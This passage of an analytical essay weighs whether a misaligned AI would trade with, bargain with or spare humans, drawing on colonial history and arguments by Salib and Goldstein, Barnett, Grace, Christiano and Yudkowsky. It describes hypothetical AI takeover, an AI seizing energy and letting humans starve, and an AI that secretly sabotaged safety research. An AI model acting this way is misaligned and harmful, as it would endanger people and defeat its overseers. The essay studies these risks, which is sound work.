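
In the total of 5,001, a distant deal is worth as much as one made today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but more deals are not always enough. If each side valued every deal 0.1 percent less than the one before it, an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be worth more. Deals might follow one another within seconds or grow in value, and then the argument would hold. Even then, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein recognize this and hope that legal rights would signal humans' peaceful intentions.

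Their proposal also depends heavily on human labor. They accept that trade in existing resources would end once those resources had been traded, and that legal rights would then protect humans only if human work was still valuable. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for mathematics. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to survive, it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

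Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would risk heavy losses in a war. They do not think rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no losses; in that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They admit that an AI might use its earnings to become that strong. To prevent this, they would bar AI from improving its own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons.

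Around Hudson Bay, repeated trade kept the peace for generations with hardly any courts. In the American South, trade did not protect the Creeks once planters wanted their land. Legal rights did not protect the Cherokee either, because neither Georgia nor Andrew Jackson respected those rights.

Even a legal system that enforces contracts can leave a people with little land. Māori lost much of theirs through sales that New Zealand's Native Land Court had made easier. If AI systems earned far more than humans, they could buy land and power plants in the same way without breaking any law.

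### How much could humans get in a settlement?

Matthew Barnett, whose company Mechanize builds training environments for AI, thinks a misaligned AI would probably prefer a deal to a war. In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024), he points out that people routinely cooperate with strangers who do not share their goals. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Trying to seize the world would take a lot of resources, and the AI might be caught or lose. Humans could live comfortably on their investments and government benefits.

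Barnett also argues that AI systems would have their own reasons to respect human property. They would want secure property rights so they could plan ahead. Each system would eventually become obsolete, so it would not want a rule that let the strong rob the old and weak.

Colonial Australia is a difficult case for this part of Barnett's argument. Settlers valued secure property, and they too grew old. But their law protected settlers' land from other settlers while treating Aboriginal land as belonging to no one. AI systems could similarly agree to respect one another's property and leave humans out. Barnett's reasoning is stronger if the human and AI economies are so entangled that seizing human property would endanger everyone else's, as they might be if humans owned shares in the companies that ran the AI.

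The argument that war is wasteful has more support. Spain found it cheaper to supply the Chichimecas than to fight them. But a stronger side will not give more in a settlement than it would lose by fighting. *Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with partly misaligned AI, describes an AI that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world and offers to give up the attempt in return for 20 percent of what is at stake. If its developers then reveal defenses that reduce its chance to 5 percent, the AI's share falls too.

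The same reasoning works against humans when the AI is likely to win. Suppose, in the bargaining model for treaties, that the stakes are worth 100, the AI has a 99.9 percent chance of winning, and it would suffer losses worth 1 in a war. It would then leave humans at most 1.1, with 0.1 for their chance of winning and 1 for the losses it avoids by not fighting.

A 1.1 percent share of the solar system would be immense wealth, but the same share of the Earth's land would be an area about the size of Iran, and farming now uses about a third of all land. An AI might promise humans a generous share of space later, but it would probably want the Earth's energy and metals most at the beginning, when giving them up would slow all its later growth.

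Humans could get better terms by making sure an AI would lose more if it removed them. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if the AI attacked. Native resistance had a similar effect in the Argentine grasslands, where officials paid for peace until rising land values and cheaper warfare made conquest worthwhile.

Humans and AI might fail to reach even a poor settlement. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that two common causes of war would be especially likely between them. First, each side could misjudge the other's strength, since AI abilities are hard to measure. Second, an AI that is still growing stronger cannot easily make a credible promise to keep a bargain, which is the same commitment problem that undermined so many treaties.

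For this reason some researchers want to make deals early, while humans are still the stronger side. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of an AI that secretly sabotaged safety research and has since been taken out of use. Its developers could promise it future resources in return for evidence of the sabotage. The essay treats the obstacles to such deals as roughly multiplying one another, so a single serious one, such as the AI not believing the promise, could make a deal fail. If the deal worked, humans would gain information that might help them control later systems. They would not have to rely on a dominant AI's good faith, as they would in Barnett's settlement.

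Skeptics of such deals often say that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this is because we cannot tell ants what we want, and that they could otherwise do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day and could probably keep a small cafeteria floor clean. AI can talk to us, so the comparison fails, although Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

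She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way. Ants that understood us might leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, and both sides would be better off than if we had to kill them. This is correct as a point about trade, but the deal closely resembles an American removal treaty. The United States could communicate with the Cherokee and the Choctaw, and used that ability to bargain for their departure.

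### Would a little kindness be enough?

The remaining possibility is that AI would spare humans because it cared about them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that very slight concern might be enough, since keeping humans alive would take so few of a superintelligence's resources. Carl Shulman, who also researches advanced AI, largely agrees.

Yudkowsky agrees that keeping humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources, but argues that this does not matter unless the AI has a motive to keep them. In his comparison, if the sun's whole output were the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to a stranger who asked, but he has no reason to. Even if he handed out $77 at random until his money was gone, he would be very unlikely to fund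 any particular project, because there are far more possible projects than he could pay for.

Yudkowsky also thinks the size of the solar system does not affect whether an AI would spare humans. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need roughly 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but still far less than the planet receives. An AI would therefore not need a large solar system to keep humans alive, but it would do so only if it cared about them.

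His argument refutes the claim that abundance alone would make AI generous, but not Christiano's view that AI would have a motive for generosity, if a weak one. The two disagree about how likely that motive is. The comparison with random spending probably makes it look too unlikely, because developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. They train AI on human writing and reward it for helping people, which makes some concern for humans more likely than concern for an arbitrary project. But nobody yet knows whether such concern would last in a much more capable system.

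Colonial governments often had a weak motive of this kind, but they frequently stopped acting on it even when doing so took few resources. Britain required Western Australia to reserve only about 1 percent of its revenue for Aboriginal welfare, but the colonists soon had the requirement abolished. Before allotment, Native nations held only about 7 percent of the land in the contiguous United States, and they still lost most of it.

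Many humanitarians in London and the eastern United States sincerely wanted native peoples to survive. Distance made this easier, since they did not want the land themselves. But they usually had to rely on settlers, or on governments that answered to settlers, to carry out their wishes. An AI that cared about humans would not have this problem if it was in charge of everything. But if many AI systems were competing for resources, those that cared about humans might be in much the same position as the humanitarians.

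Concern for native peoples was more effective when it coincided with the interests of those in power. Las Casas's campaign against the encomenderos also promised the Spanish Crown revenue, and Gordon needed the Fijian chiefs he wanted to protect. Similarly, slight kindness might be enough for an AI to keep humans if it had little to gain by removing them. That might be the case if it could get all the energy it wanted elsewhere.

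A well-meaning AI could also do harm, as allotment and Canada's residential schools did even though many of their supporters meant well. Christiano's argument requires an AI to care at least a little about what humans themselves want. An AI that cared only about their health, or about some idea of how they ought to live, might feed them well and still decide where they lived and who raised their children.
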